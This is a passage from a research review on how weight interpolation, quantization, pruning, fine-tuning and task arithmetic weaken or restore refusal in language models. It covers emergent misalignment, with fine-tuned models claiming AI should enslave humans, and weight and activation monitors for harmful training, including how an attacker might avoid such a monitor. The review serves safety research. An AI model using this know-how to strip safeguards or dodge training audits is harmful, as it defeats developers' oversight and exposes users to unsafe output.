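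Harmlessness was part of the reward for OpenLLaMA, but the average reward can rise even when the model refuses less often, if its answers become more helpful. Lin and colleagues didn't report refusals separately. It's also unclear whether reverting the early layers is safe, since nearly all the transplanted refusals in the Llama pair that Zong and colleagues studied came from the first half of the network. But Zong and colleagues copied whole layers into a less safe model, while Lin and colleagues moved a few layers slightly towards a model that had already had supervised training.

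### Extrapolation beyond the tuned model

If moving back along the line weakens what post-training taught, moving past λ = 1 might strengthen it. Hu and colleagues tried this with Gemma-3-12B and found only damage:

| λ | IFEval | Hardest MATH problems | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tuned) | 77.1% | 55.8% | 39.8% |
| 1.1 | 75.4% | 55.1% | 38.4% |
| 1.4 | 64.5% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
| 1.7 | 43.6% | 10.4% | 22.2% |
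| 2.0 | 10.4% | 0.6% | 11.6% |

At λ = 2, the model did little better than guessing on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and followed instructions less often than the base model.

*Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (2024) introduces ExPO, a method that extrapolates from two checkpoints of the same model, and reports that it improves various public models without further training. In the reviews experiment by Rofin and colleagues, extrapolating beyond the positive model produced more positive text, and fluency remained stable.

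In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) added one layer to supervised models and trained only that layer with DPO. They then mixed the output scores with and without the new layer, where λ = 0 is the supervised model and λ = 1 the DPO-trained one. Raising λ from 1 to 2, beyond the DPO-trained model, improved some results and worsened others. In Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 24.4% to 34.3%, while accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60.7% to 54.7%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 45.1% to 50.3%, but ratings of the second reply in a conversation fell from 6.7 to 5.6 out of 10.

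The length of the step explains much of the disagreement. In Altaf's measurements of OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning changed the base model's weights by 9.8%, and the DPO stage that followed changed them by only 0.4%. Extrapolating to λ = 1.5 would add a further 4.9% for fine-tuning and 0.2% for DPO. Because the same λ can move the model about 25 times further past its trained weights, a method can work well for preference training and fail when applied to post-training as a whole. Zhu and colleagues avoid part of the problem by extrapolating the outputs, which leaves the calculations inside the network unchanged.

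None of these experiments reports refusal rates beyond λ = 1. Larger margins would presumably make a model refuse more, but they would also push borderline harmless requests over the refusal threshold, as happened on XSTest when *ALIGNBEAM* gave the aligned model more influence.

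## Random noise, compression and further training

Interpolation moves a tuned model's weights straight towards those of its base model. Developers more often change weights for unrelated reasons, when they store them in fewer bits, delete some to save memory, or train the model on a new task. None of these changes is meant to move the model towards its base, but each can weaken refusal. Random noise is a useful comparison because it changes the weights in no particular direction.

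### The safety basin

In 2024, Peng and colleagues followed their sweep from Llama 2 to its chat version with sweeps in random directions. They drew a random number for every weight and scaled the noise to the size of each layer:

d̂ᵢ = (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) ‖θᵢ‖, θ(α) = θ + α d̂,

where θᵢ is the weights of layer i and dᵢ its noise. At α = 0.1, every layer receives noise a tenth of its own size. Without the scaling, the same noise could swamp a layer with small weights and hardly affect another.

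In chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, small amounts of random noise in the weights barely changed the attack success rate on 80 AdvBench requests, but with more noise it rose abruptly. Peng and colleagues call the region where the rate stays flat a safety basin, and found that larger models have wider ones. Accuracy on three MMLU subjects was highest without noise and declined gradually as noise increased. Light noise therefore began to reduce capability while refusal was still intact, and models past the edge of the basin no longer refused but could still write fluently.

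Adding noise to a model's weights sometimes made it safer. Jailbreak prompts found for particular weights often stopped working after those weights were slightly perturbed, though the Llama 2 result rests on only four working prompts.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, dispute the contrast between safety and capability. They added noise of the same absolute size to every weight of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and found basins for general knowledge, mathematics and coding as well as for safety. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the one for general knowledge, and coding failed sooner than general knowledge. The safety basin was much narrower than the general knowledge basin only in Mistral, so random noise doesn't consistently destroy safety first.

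The flat regions appeared when Chen and colleagues scored generated answers as right or wrong, while scores based on probabilities changed smoothly. Steadily shrinking margins would produce this pattern, as they can in interpolation. Chen and colleagues think margins are not the full explanation, because inside a basin the wording often changed while the answer stayed correct. But margins could also explain this, since a model can have a wide margin for the answer and a narrow one for the wording.

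The direction in which a model's weights move matters far more than how far they move. When Chen and colleagues used an optimizer to find the most damaging direction, a small step in that direction ruined every ability. Ten steps of training on harmful AdvBench examples gave a direction in which safety collapsed quickly while the other abilities survived. Moving the weights in the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version had much the same effect as adding random noise.

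They also prove that a wide basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, but the guarantee is tiny in practice. It applies to a model with random noise of standard deviation σ added to its weights. If that noisy model is safe on a share p of prompts, then after a weight change of length ‖Δ‖ it is safe on at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖Δ‖/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B they use σ = 0.003 and p = 0.9, so the guarantee falls to 50% at ‖Δ‖ = 0.0038. Spread evenly over seven billion weights, that is about 0.00000005 per weight, far below what bf16 can store for a typical weight.

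### VISAGE

Peng and colleagues summarize the basin in a score called VISAGE:

VISAGE = average of [S_max − S(α)] over α between −0.5 and 0.5, for points where S(α) < S_max.

S is the attack success rate and S_max is 100, so a higher score means a safer model. The score is an average over three random directions. Llama-2-7B-chat scores 85.3 with its default system prompt. Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 scores 74.1 with its default system prompt and 20.8 without one.

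The condition at the end of the formula excludes from the average every point where safety has failed completely. A model that refuses everything up to α = 0.1 and nothing beyond therefore scores 100, the same as one that refuses everything up to α = 0.4 and nothing beyond. This means VISAGE mainly measures the basin's depth, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge when they suggest width as a separate measure.

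"Navigating the Safety Landscape" proposes a score called VISAGE to predict how much safety a model will lose in fine-tuning, but tests this on only two models. After training on ten harmful examples, Llama 2 complied with 85.2% of 520 harmful requests and Vicuna, which has a lower VISAGE score, with 89.2%. Both models lost nearly all their safety, so the four-point difference is weak evidence that VISAGE can predict the loss.

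Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, measured VISAGE before and after harmless fine-tuning. From 15,000 ordinary instruction examples they selected 3,000 in different ways, according to the size of the gradient (how strongly each example pushes on the weights):

| Training examples | Qwen2.5-7B, VISAGE | Qwen2.5-7B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, VISAGE | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success |
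|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.5 | 2.1% | 67.7 | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 48.8 | 18.4% | 48.9 | 15.1% |
| Random | 57.0 | 12.7% | 52.8 | 9.8% |
| Gradients near the median | 65.5 | 5.8% | 59.3 | 4.9% |

Within each model, VISAGE and the attack success rate give the same ranking, so VISAGE adds little here to a plain safety test. Across models, it predicts the wrong order, since Qwen started with the higher VISAGE but lost more safety on random examples. This comparison isn't conclusive, because Bach and colleagues calibrated the range of α separately for each model.

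### How rounding can erase an update

Quantization stores each weight as one of a few levels, with a scale factor shared by a group of weights. Suppose the weights in a group follow a bell curve and 16 levels (4 bits) span six standard deviations. The levels are then 0.4 standard deviations apart, and the typical rounding error is 0.4/√12, or about 12% of the size of the weights. Altaf measured post-training updates of 1% to 13% of the size of the weights, so simple 4-bit rounding can disturb a model as much as post-training changed it. Many 4-bit models still refuse harmful requests, presumably because most of the error points in harmless directions. With four levels (2 bits), the error is about 58%. Peng and colleagues found models completely broken at 50% of each layer's norm. Practical methods do considerably better than simple rounding.

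Rounding can also act more like reversion than like noise. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weight that post-training moved from 5.0 to 5.3, where rounding to the nearest integer returns it to 5.0 and erases the update. But the example depends on the base weight sitting exactly on a rounding level. If the weight had moved from 5.4 to 5.6, rounding would give 6.0 and triple the change. When base weights are spread evenly between rounding levels, rounding cancels small updates in most weights and magnifies them in a few, and the average change stays the same.

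Their experiment happens to satisfy the special condition. The base model was DeepSeek-V3, whose developer released the weights in 8-bit FP8. Yu and colleagues converted it to 16 bits, fine-tuned it on dialogues in a distinctive style, and quantized it back to FP8. Both scores run from 0 to 2:

| Version | Trained style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Tuned model, 16-bit | 1.709 | 1.438 |
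| FP8, standard scale | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| FP8, scale searched for the smallest rounding error | 0.260 | 1.571 |
| FP8, scale searched to preserve the direction of each change | 1.718 | 1.380 |

In the fourth row, the model returns almost completely to base-model behaviour but keeps its general ability. Minimizing the rounding error probably brought back something close to the original FP8 levels, on which most small updates round to zero. The last row uses the method that Yu and colleagues propose, which picks the scale that keeps the most weights on the same side of their base values. This method restored the style even though its total rounding error was larger than with the standard scale.

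This work tested a conversational style on a toy dataset, not safety. But preference training can change weights very little, as in OLMo 2 1B, so a developer who fine-tunes a model released in 8 bits has reason to check whether it still refuses harmful requests after converting it back to 8 bits.

### Refusal in quantized models

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a quantized model that still writes well also still refuses. The study covers 51 combinations of six models, of up to about 7 billion parameters, with various formats: a series called GGUF with about 2 to 8 bits per weight, and two 4-bit methods, AWQ and GPTQ. In ten combinations, refusal of AdvBench requests fell by at least 11 points while text quality, measured by similarity to reference answers, held steady, dropped slightly or improved. Some of them, with changes in percentage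 points:

| Model and format | Text quality | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2, GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral 7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GGUF 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ models are among the ten. In GGUF formats with four or more bits, the refusal rate measured by the judge model never changed by more than 2.8 points, so the number of bits alone doesn't explain the difference. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) attributes the loss of safety to the usual objective of quantization, which is to reproduce the original weights or outputs as closely as possible and includes nothing specific to refusal. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for why some 4-bit formats preserve refusal so much better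 than others.

The refusal direction hardly moved in the quantized models that Kadadekar probed. Its cosine with the original was above 0.97 in all of them, including those that had mostly stopped refusing. However, the models that lost most refusals also replaced their stock refusal openings with more varied ones. This fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that much of safety tuning acts on the first few tokens.

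Similarity to a reference answer is a weak measure of capability, so these results don't prove that capability survived. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, offer a firmer comparison, with human ratings of answers to 1,067 sensitive questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the ratings were:

| Version | Safe | Unsafe | Gibberish or repetition |
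|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 90.6% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| 4-bit (QUIK) | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| 2-bit (QUIP#) | 78.8% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| 16-bit, refusal direction removed | 58.7% | 37.0% | 1.5% |

The 4-bit version was as safe as the original. In the 2-bit version, unsafe answers nearly doubled and broken answers rose ninefold, so safety declined along with general quality.

AQLM, another 2-bit method, reduced capability more than safety. An automatic judge rated 89.0% of answers safe, down from 93.1%, while accuracy on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety, fell from 73.9% to 59.8%. Removing the model's refusal direction left its SafetyBench score at 73.9%, so the test evidently measures knowledge rather than willingness to refuse. The safest method also varies by model. QUIK was the best 4-bit option for Llama but the worst for Mistral, where it lowered the share of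 safe answers by 8.4 points.

A developer can also use quantization to repair a model's safety. *Q-realign* (2026) trains each layer's quantization parameters to restore the separation between harmful and harmless inputs. It reports repairing the safety of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model in 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

### Pruning for size

Pruning to save memory doesn't target safety-related weights, unlike the pruning by Wei and colleagues. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) removed whole layers from small models. The refusal rate for unsafe prompts fell in every model family, from a range of 66–97% to 29–51%.

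Developers usually retrain a pruned model briefly to recover its abilities, and whether refusal comes back depends on the training data. The study's original Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining that included safety examples reproduced this behaviour. A method that retrained without safety examples produced a model that refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Users might well prefer this model, and a developer who tested only for over-refusal would count it as an improvement.

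The effect of pruning also depends on which weights are removed. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) removed weights associated with unsafe answers, and the refusal rate on one dataset rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) gradually removed the neurons most important for safety while preference training taught the rest of the network to take over their role. In four models, this made safety much harder to break by pruning and cut the success of some attacks by up to 90%.

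### The elasticity argument

Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the data are harmless, as it did in the experiments by Bach and colleagues. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain such losses by a property they call elasticity: a tuned model tends to return to the behaviour it learned in pre-training. They derive it from data compression, in five steps:

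1. Prediction is equivalent to compression. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Better predictions give shorter codes.
2. A dataset can be drawn as a tree. Each response is a path of binary tokens, and the weight of a node is the share of responses that pass through it. A model of limited size reproduces only the top d levels.
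3. Huffman coding, which gives common paths short codes, compresses this shortened tree as well as possible.
4. Training on several datasets amounts to compressing one pooled tree, in which each dataset counts in proportion to its size.
5. Let the pre-training data be k times as large as the alignment data, and add a small third dataset. The fit to the alignment data then worsens about k times as fast as the fit to the pre-training data.

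Ji and colleagues compare further training to a force pulling on two springs in series, which stretches the weaker spring further. Pre-training data can exceed alignment data by orders of magnitude, so further training should weaken alignment before it weakens what the model learned in pre-training.

The theorem assumes that response frequencies follow a power law, with a few responses very common and the rest rare. Ji and colleagues name this as its main theoretical limitation. The theorem depends on some assumption of this kind, because if the three datasets had no responses in common, pooling in the third would lower the log-probability of every response in the other two by the same amount. Pooling also ignores the order of training, although a model's latest training usually affects it most. In step 5, the fit to both older datasets gets worse, so the theorem shows the model losing alignment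 faster than it loses pre-training, but doesn't show it moving back towards the base model.

Their first experiment tests resistance. They saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and collected each one's answers to new prompts. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the difference was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the two directions use different target texts, and some texts are easier to predict regardless of the model's training history. Comparing each loss with the loss of the checkpoint that wrote the text would correct for this.

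In a second experiment, which tests rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on a larger number of safe answers started out safer, but they lost safety faster and ended up less safe than the others. Safety fell steeply at first and then levelled off. The fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pre-training. But training on unsafe examples directly teaches a model to give unsafe answers, so the fall doesn't by itself show that the models were being pulled back towards their pre-trained behaviour.

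### Traces of earlier training

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, separate the push from new data from a pull that comes from the model's own current answers. In the simplest case, a single-token answer, the pull on alignment is proportional to

−π⁺ Σ(π̃⁺)² + π⁻ Σ(π̃⁻)²,

where π⁺ and π⁻ are the probabilities of an aligned and a non-aligned answer, and each sum measures how concentrated the answers of that kind are. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time and its harmful answers are spread evenly over ten options. If it always refuses in the same way, the pull is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If its refusals are also spread over ten options, it is −0.08.

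This formula does not include the pre-training data, so a model could lose alignment quickly without any special tendency to return to its base model. Further training can also restore alignment. Huang and colleagues found that models trained on bad advice recovered within a few steps of training on good advice.

To test whether the variety of refusals matters, they trained models on one fixed refusal, ten stock refusals, ordinary refusals, or refusals rewritten in ten styles. At the same level of safety, models trained on less varied refusals lost safety faster. This held even when the later training used general instructions unrelated to safety, a control that the rebound experiment by Ji and colleagues lacked.

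In reply to elasticity, Huang and colleagues mainly examine what remains of safety training after it is reversed. They trained models towards safety, then trained them on unsafe answers until the safety rate was within half a percentage point of its starting value. In Gemma-2-2B, the original safe answers were still more likely than in the starting model, although elasticity alone would suggest that little of the first stage is left. Their average log-probability per token was −1.376 in the starting model, compared with −1.152 after reversal of a 128-step first stage and −1.041 after reversal of a 1,024-step one. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of a token rose from 25% to 32% and 35% respectively. When the safety training was repeated, models with a longer first stage became safe again faster.

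Some of this trace may be unrelated to safety. The safe answers came from one Qwen model, so Gemma may have kept Qwen's style. Training on unsafe answers to similar requests could also make the topic more familiar, and a copy trained only on those answers would show how much this contributes. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning with very small learning rates, so the effect may differ after industrial post-training.

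Harmful training can also leave a trace. Huang and colleagues trained models on harmful advice and then corrected them, but a few more steps of training on the harmful data made the models broadly misaligned again. A normal score on a safety test therefore doesn't mean that retraining has removed what the model learned.

### Behaviour and weights

A return to old behaviour is not a return to old weights. Take a model with two weights whose output is their sum. It starts at (0, 0), safety training moves it to (1, 0), and later training moves it to (1, −1). The output is back at zero, but the weights are further from the start than before. The position along the line from base to tuned model is

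λ̂ = (θ_new − θ_base) · τ / ‖τ‖²,

which is still 1 in this example. By this measure the weights haven't reverted at all.

There is stronger evidence that real models revert in behaviour than that their weights revert. When Bach and colleagues fine-tuned models on the examples with the largest gradients, the models' predictions ended up closer to the base model's than when they used examples with median gradients (a KL divergence of 0.51 against 0.68 in Llama), and further from the aligned model's (0.14 against 0.06). Many of the large-gradient examples ask for very short answers, which may explain the shift without any elastic pull towards the base model.

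Bach and colleagues also compared the gradients with the direction from the aligned weights back to the base weights, using only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most in each part of the network. In the last layer's MLP in Llama, the average cosine was 0.104 for large gradients and 0.102 for median ones, and the middle layers showed no effect. Training moves weights against the gradient, so a positive cosine would mean movement away from the base, unless the sign was already reversed. Calculating λ̂ for the fine-tuned checkpoints would answer the question more directly.

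## Adding and subtracting weight differences

Task arithmetic takes the weight difference from one training run and adds it to a model, subtracts it, or moves it to another model. If adding the difference makes a model start refusing, the difference is sufficient for refusal in that model, as in a successful transplant. Unlike a transplant, which copies chosen layers, task arithmetic usually changes every weight at once.

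### Addition, negation and analogy

*Editing models with task arithmetic*, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2022, defines three operations. Each produces a new vector τ_new and applies it as θ_new = θ + λτ_new, with λ chosen on separate validation data:

| Operation | τ_new | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | −τ | Forget a task |
| Addition | τ₁ + τ₂ + … | Combine several tasks in one model |
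| Analogy | τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) | Learn task D, where A is to B as C is to D |

A developer might want to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative but have labels only for Amazon reviews. The analogy takes the vector for Amazon sentiment, adds the vector from training on unlabelled Yelp text, and subtracts the vector from training on unlabelled Amazon text. For the small version of T5, an early language model, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, closing about half the gap to the 91.1% achieved by training on Yelp labels. For image classifiers, adding two task vectors kept 98.9% of the accuracy of separate specialist models on average, and adding all eight kept 91.2%.

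The negation experiment is the ancestor of later work on safety. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, and scored 1,000 generated texts with a toxicity classifier. They checked fluency by perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on Wikipedia text:

| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity (lower is better) |
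|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

Subtraction cut the number of toxic texts from about 48 to 8 with little loss of fluency. The model in the last row produced no toxic texts because it could no longer produce language. The comparison with the random vector shows that the direction mattered, but not that it represents toxicity. Fine-tuning on toxic comments also teaches a model to write like an online commenter, and moving away from that style might reduce toxicity too. Subtracting a vector trained on polite comments would have been a more informative control.

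This mixture of contents causes problems in larger models. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that plain subtraction did not reduce toxicity effectively in LLaMA-2-7B, because the toxic vector shared components with other task vectors, and removing those components harmed reasoning and general knowledge. The paper's method first removes from the toxic vector the components it shares with seven unrelated fine-tunes, including ones on physics books and Roman novels. Subtracting the remainder from the model reduced toxicity and preserved accuracy on the control tasks.

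### Why the arithmetic works

The simplest explanation is the first-order approximation that Rofin and colleagues used for film reviews. If a model's outputs change in proportion to the change in its weights, adding two weight changes adds their effects. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They added the same eight task vectors to the real network and to its linear approximation around the pre-trained weights. For the smallest model, average accuracy rose from 48.4% to 71.4% in the real network but only to 57.1% in the approximation. The network's nonlinear part evidently contributes too, so linearity can't be the whole explanation.

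They propose a weaker condition, weight disentanglement. Let D_t be the set of inputs that belong to task t, with no overlap between tasks. The model f is disentangled if

f(x; θ₀ + Σ α_t τ_t) = Σ g_t(x; α_t τ_t) + g₀(x),

where g_t(x) = 0 for every x outside D_t, and g₀(x) = 0 for every x inside any of the tasks. In words, each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. Given a photo of a traffic sign, the combined model behaves as if it had received only the traffic-sign vector, and on inputs that belong to no task it behaves like the original. The functions g_t don't have to be linear.

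As Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out, this property is equivalent to task arithmetic working, so it describes the method's success more than it explains it. It can be measured by counting how often the combined model's prediction differs from that of a model with only the relevant task vector added. In CLIP, such differences were rare close to the pre-trained weights and became common when the coefficients exceeded 1. The property also depends on pre-training. When the researchers fine-tuned randomly initialized networks, the separate models reached 48.5% accuracy on their own tasks, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as an untrained network.

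*Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that if each task relies on its own set of internal features, this specialization both disentangles the weights and makes the weight vectors perpendicular. Ilharco and colleagues had found that task vectors are usually close to perpendicular, and speculated that this limits interference. However, perpendicular vectors can still interact. For example, if a model's output is the product of its two weights, which start at (0, 0), adding either (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone leaves the output at zero, but adding both gives 1.

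Some parts of alignment fit the requirement that tasks have separate inputs better than others. Few mathematics problems are harmful requests, so a refusal vector and a mathematics vector could come close to meeting it. Honesty and tone affect answers on almost every topic, so their inputs can't be separate from those of other tasks. Harmful fine-tuning and refusal training also act on the same prompts. In these cases the theory doesn't guarantee that the effects will add up.

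### Contrastive weight steering

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, deal with unwanted contents in a task vector by training two small fine-tunes from the same model. One teaches a behaviour and the other teaches its opposite. The steering vector is

w = θ₊ − θ₋,

which is also the difference between the two task vectors, because the starting weights cancel out. So does anything that both runs learned equally, such as the topic and format of the training data.

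Suppose both runs change a two-weight model by (0.08, 0) to learn the format, and the behaviour adds (0, 0.05) in one run and (0, −0.05) in the other. The task vectors are (0.08, 0.05) and (0.08, −0.05), so their difference is w = (0, 0.10). Subtracting only the first task vector would also remove the format. In practice the shared part doesn't cancel exactly, because two runs don't learn it in the same way, as Altaf's repeated instruction runs showed.

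Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and to make models misaligned on purpose. They compared it with activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations while the model runs. Weight steering often generalized better to prompts unlike the training data before it degraded the model's general abilities. Both methods damage the model if the steering is too strong. They also tested weight steering on models that fine-tuning on a task had made more sycophantic or less likely to refuse harmful requests. It partly reversed these changes and kept the gains on the task.

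One possible reason for the wider reach is that a steering vector shifts the activations by the same amount for every prompt, while a weight change ΔW shifts them by ΔWx, which depends on the incoming activation x. A weight change can therefore have a large effect on relevant prompts and a small one elsewhere. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that steering and fine-tuning can express different functions, and finds that training both together works better than training either alone.

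*First-Order Steering* (2026) treats activation steering as a first-order approximation of a weight update, and uses this to translate trained updates into steering vectors. These vectors controlled both single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing activation methods. Some of the advantage of weight steering may therefore come from learning the direction by training, and activation steering can also use directions learned this way.

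### Emergent misalignment

Fierro and Roger tried to detect emergent misalignment in weights, where training a model on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found harmful behaviour unrelated to code, such as claims that AI should enslave humans. According to Nature Asia's press summary of the study, *人工知能* (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model.

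The apparent purpose of the training data matters. In *Emergent Misalignment*, the team's earlier conference paper, the effect disappeared when the requests gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. Alignment scores fell in all four models after training on insecure code.

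The insecure-code update is not disentangled as Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues define the term, because it changes answers far outside its own task. Adding such an update to another model through task arithmetic could transfer the misalignment along with the skill. Merging experiments could test whether this happens.

Emergent misalignment could be a form of partial reversion, in which narrow training weakens earlier alignment, but this can't be the full explanation because the effect also occurs in models with little or no trained alignment to lose. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it in models without safety training, and *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it in the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which attributes the effect to reversion, compares activation directions from insecure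 code with directions from toxic text. It finds a strongly similar pair, one from each, which suggests that alignment suppresses both through shared structure.

Wang and colleagues propose that the training strengthens something already present in the model. They used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler components, to compare models before and after fine-tuning. One component, a "toxic persona", controlled the misalignment most strongly and predicted which models would show it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored alignment.

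The narrow skill also mostly develops before the broad misalignment. In the early-stopping experiments of *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the skill and no misalignment. The final weight difference in those runs therefore includes changes that added little to the skill.

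### Monitoring weights for harmful training

Behavioural tests can miss emergent misalignment if they don't include the right questions. Fierro and Roger made an "evil" direction from two opposite fine-tunes and measured its cosine similarity with the updates from other training runs. They report preliminary evidence that a higher similarity indicates emergent misalignment. A developer could check this during training without running any prompts, which might expose rare behaviour that the tests never trigger.

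Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, developed a similar idea into an auditing method, TRACE. It targets training on harmful answers, not emergent misalignment. They first fine-tune copies of a model on harmful compliance, on refusals, or on ordinary tasks, and average the updates of each kind. The average harmful update is μ_C, and μ_N is the midpoint between the refusal and ordinary averages. They then find the non-negative coefficients that best reproduce an unknown update,

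ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N,

and calculate the score s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N). Coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9, for example, give a score of 0.25. The score is a position between two reference points and doesn't directly estimate the share of harmful examples.

To test it, they trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples, with ten runs at each of 19 proportions. Within each model, the score ranked the runs almost perfectly by the harmful share (rank correlations of 0.986 to 0.992), though it varied more when the share was very low. In a control with identical harmful prompts, the score rose when the model was trained on compliant answers and generally fell when it was trained on refusals. The method therefore detects how the model learned to respond to the prompts, not just whether they were in the training data.

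Across four test settings, TRACE separated harmful fine-tunes from others with an AUROC of 0.91 to 1.00. The size of the update scored only 0.64 to 0.74, and measures based on the update's singular values scored 0.63 to 0.68. This agrees with Altaf's finding that the content of training affects the direction of an update much more than its shape.

TRACE needs the original model and at least a few reference runs from it. Bao and colleagues needed four to eight runs of each kind to get close to the results of their full set. A bigger concern is that training can make a model more harmful even when the answers in the training data are harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewrote the instructions in ordinary training examples so that the model was more inclined to refuse them, but kept the harmless answers. Training on these examples made the model's responses to real harmful requests more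 harmful. An auditor whose reference runs all used openly harmful answers might miss this. An attacker who knew the reference directions could presumably also avoid them during training, as Lee and colleagues did to defeat their own repair.

An alternative is to monitor activations, though this requires running the model. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, tracked seven alignment-related directions in four models. On 468 checkpoints from three datasets, their monitors missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe ones. On a fourth dataset, harmless training also moved the activations a long way, but the pattern across the seven directions still distinguished it from dangerous training. A large change in weights is likewise not in itself a sign of harm.

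### Moving post-training to another base model

Task arithmetic can also move the whole of post-training. If a developer updates a base model from θ_base to θ′_base, adding the old weight difference gives

θ_new = θ′_base + (θ_tuned − θ_base).

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, used this to make chat models in other languages. They subtracted Llama 2 from its chat version and added the result, the chat vector, to Llama 2 models that had received further pre-training in Chinese. Theirs is one of the few transfer studies to measure safety alongside instruction following. GPT-4 scored answers to 80 general questions out of 10, and GPT-3.5 judged answers to 1,400 safety prompts in seven categories. Averaged over the categories, the results for 13-billion-parameter models were:

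| Model | Instruction score | Unsafe answers | Safety answers in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese, fine-tuned on instructions | 6.13 | 21.4% | 99.9% |
| The same, plus chat vector | 7.37 | 3.4% | 100% |
| Traditional Chinese, chat vector only | 7.03 | 6.1% | 62.6% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, chat vector only | 7.07 | 0.7% | 20.9% |
| Chinese-LLaMA, half the chat vector only | 4.61 | 16.2% | 99.9% |

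The top two rows are the best evidence that safety transfers with the weight difference. Both models answered in Chinese, and the chat vector cut unsafe answers by more than four fifths while improving instruction following. The order of training also mattered. When Huang and colleagues started from Llama 2's chat version and then pre-trained and fine-tuned it in Chinese, 7.9% of answers were unsafe. Adding the vector at the end apparently avoids some of the safety loss that further training causes.

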